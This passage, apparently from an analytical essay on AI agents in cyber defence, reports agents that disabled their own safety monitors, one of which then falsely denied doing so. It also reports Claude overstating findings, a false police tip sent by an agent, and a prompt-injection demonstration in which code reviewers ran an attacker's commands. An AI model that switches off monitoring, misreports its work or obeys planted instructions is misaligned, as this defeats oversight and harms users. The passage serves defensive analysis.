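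The attackers also had good reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. For an attacker, a false claim usually wastes an attempt. A defensive agent with write access that made the same mistake could lock out an innocent employee, or declare a machine clean while an intruder was still using it. Models have improved since 2025, but a defender can still ask an agent to show the log entry behind each claim before anyone acts on it.

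Closing the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them. If the group had run an open-weight model itself, there would have been no accounts to close, and the 30 targets would have had to detect the attack on their own.

### Turning a code reviewer against its user

Companies advertise AI agents for checking software from unknown sources before anyone installs it. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, published "Friendly Fire", a demonstration in which this checking exposed the user to attack. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI to review untrusted code. Instructions in the material under review led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer, a type of attack called prompt injection. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent it.

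Milanov and Khlaaf argue that better training cannot fully solve the problem, because language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from the data they read. They also doubt that human approval is enough, because a reviewer who must authorise dozens of commands under time pressure may stop reading them, so that the agent in effect approves its own actions. The institute therefore advises against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

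The demonstration more strongly supports a narrower recommendation, which is to have the agent work on a disposable copy with no passwords and no network connection. The attack does the most damage when the agent can run any command on a machine that holds something valuable. An attacker who takes over an agent working on a disposable copy gains control of very little. The agents in DARPA's contest worked on copies of programs, and many code-reviewing agents could do the same. Defenders still should not assume that every sealed environment is secure, since OpenAI's models got out of one.

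A defensive AI that cannot act is still open to attack. An oracle that reads the same code could answer "this software is safe" because the attacker planted instructions to say so, and an administrator who trusted the answer would then install it. The institute's warning includes systems whose outputs inform security decisions, even if they run no code. But an oracle gives the administrator a chance to compare its answer with other evidence before installing the software, and that chance is lost if an agent has already run the attacker's command.

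As a proof of concept, "Friendly Fire" shows that an attack can work, but not how often criminals use it or how often it would succeed against a company with reasonable precautions. Even a low success rate would be a concern, because attackers can try many variations and publish the one that works.

### Agents that switched off the alarms

An agent can weaken a defence without any attacker being involved. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's internal coding work in October:

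- On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system. Its instructions included not sending messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off the security alerts.
- On 6 October, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was copying code from another project and removed its own monitor. It then told the programmer that it had not done so.

OpenAI found several other cases in which agents had started software with monitoring switched off. It has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or have a tendency to evade oversight. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

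Whatever the agents' motives were, in the first case an instruction about chat messages led to the loss of security alerts. A person might have asked whether the instruction was meant to cover the alerts. An agent that repairs systems during an attack will receive many hurried instructions like this, and will often work close to the code that raises alarms.

The simplest protection is to keep the monitor outside the agent's reach, so that no instruction, however badly phrased, can lead the agent to remove it. Separate software can check that the monitor is still running and pause the agent if it isn't. The denial in the second case is a reason to rely on this check instead of asking the agent. The check needs few resources and would work equally well whether the agent removed the monitor out of overeagerness, to evade it, or because of instructions planted by a criminal.

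### A false tip to the police

Some wrong actions can go unnoticed for much longer than a wrongly locked account, which usually brings a complaint within hours. The Business Times reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October, all from its own tests and internal use. The police site marked the tip as spam, and the direct harm seems to have been small. But the tip took about two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

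Although Claude was not defending anyone in this case, it would be tempting to give a defensive agent the same ability, because reporting a suspected fraudster to the police or his bank is often the right response. A false report can cause an innocent person serious trouble, and the company that sent it may hear nothing for weeks. Requiring a person to approve each report would do little harm by comparison, because a report to the police rarely has to go out within seconds, whereas a self-spreading program may have to be cut off that quickly.

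Anthropic responded to the wider set of incidents by removing the affordance: it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The most damaging mistake by defensive software in recent years came from a routine update that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, and it did not involve AI agents. The update was meant to help software that monitors Windows computers for attacks to recognise a particular attack technique. According to the company's own analysis, the update made the software try to read a 21st value from a list that had only 20. Because the software ran with kernel privileges, reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer.

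Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed. People had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

Ordinary code ran as its programmers had written it, on millions of machines at nearly the same time. No model misjudged a threat, and no attacker planted an instruction. Replacing a defensive agent with a predictor and a fixed rule would therefore not remove this kind of risk if the rule had the same privileges and everybody received changes to it at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, this was a harmful action with a low probability but an enormous blast radius.

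A proof that the software never reads outside its lists would have ruled out this crash. Sending the update to a few computers first would have limited the damage from this and many other mistakes. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since adopted staged releases. Their drawback is that computers in the later stages wait longer for protection, which matters when the update is meant to stop an attack that is already spreading.

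The same precaution suits defensive agents. An agent could isolate one suspicious machine immediately but need a person's approval before isolating a hundred. People can set such a limit without predicting why the agent might be wrong.

### Failures that leave no report

Companies choose which incidents to describe, and first accounts often contain mistakes. Anthropic initially wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second during the spying campaign, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Hugging Face had to clarify that Modal Labs, a company named in its reconstruction, had not itself been hacked. When OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate its models' behaviour, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The ignored alarm of 27 June fell outside that period.

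Even a complete and accurate account of one incident can't show how common such incidents are. Two agents that disabled their monitoring would be alarming among a hundred agents but much less so among ten million. A single case is more useful for refuting a general claim. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that AI agents can get through a real company's defences without human direction, and that defenders don't always need an agent with write access to stop them.

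Comparing agentic with non-agentic defences is even harder, because an agent's failures are easier to see. When an agent deletes a file or locks out a hospital, there is a victim, a time and usually a log entry. A classifier that gives a stolen login a 2% chance of being fraudulent raises no alarm, so the company may discover the theft months later or never. If it does, its report will probably blame the thief rather than the classifier.

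Suppose an agent and a predictor each make 100 serious mistakes, and investigators trace 90 of the agent's mistakes back to it but only 10 of the predictor's. The agent will appear nine times as dangerous in the published cases, although the two are equally unreliable. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The bias could be smaller, since an agent's silent mistakes, such as wrongly closing an alert, are as easy to miss as a predictor's.

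Defenders can reduce the problem by replaying old attacks. For example, researchers could test a predictor, a read-only agent and a set of fixed rules on the actions Hugging Face recorded, giving each system only what the company's tools had recorded up to each point in the attack. They could then compare when each system raised the alarm and what it would have shut off. They would also need to run the same systems on quiet weekends to count the false alarms.
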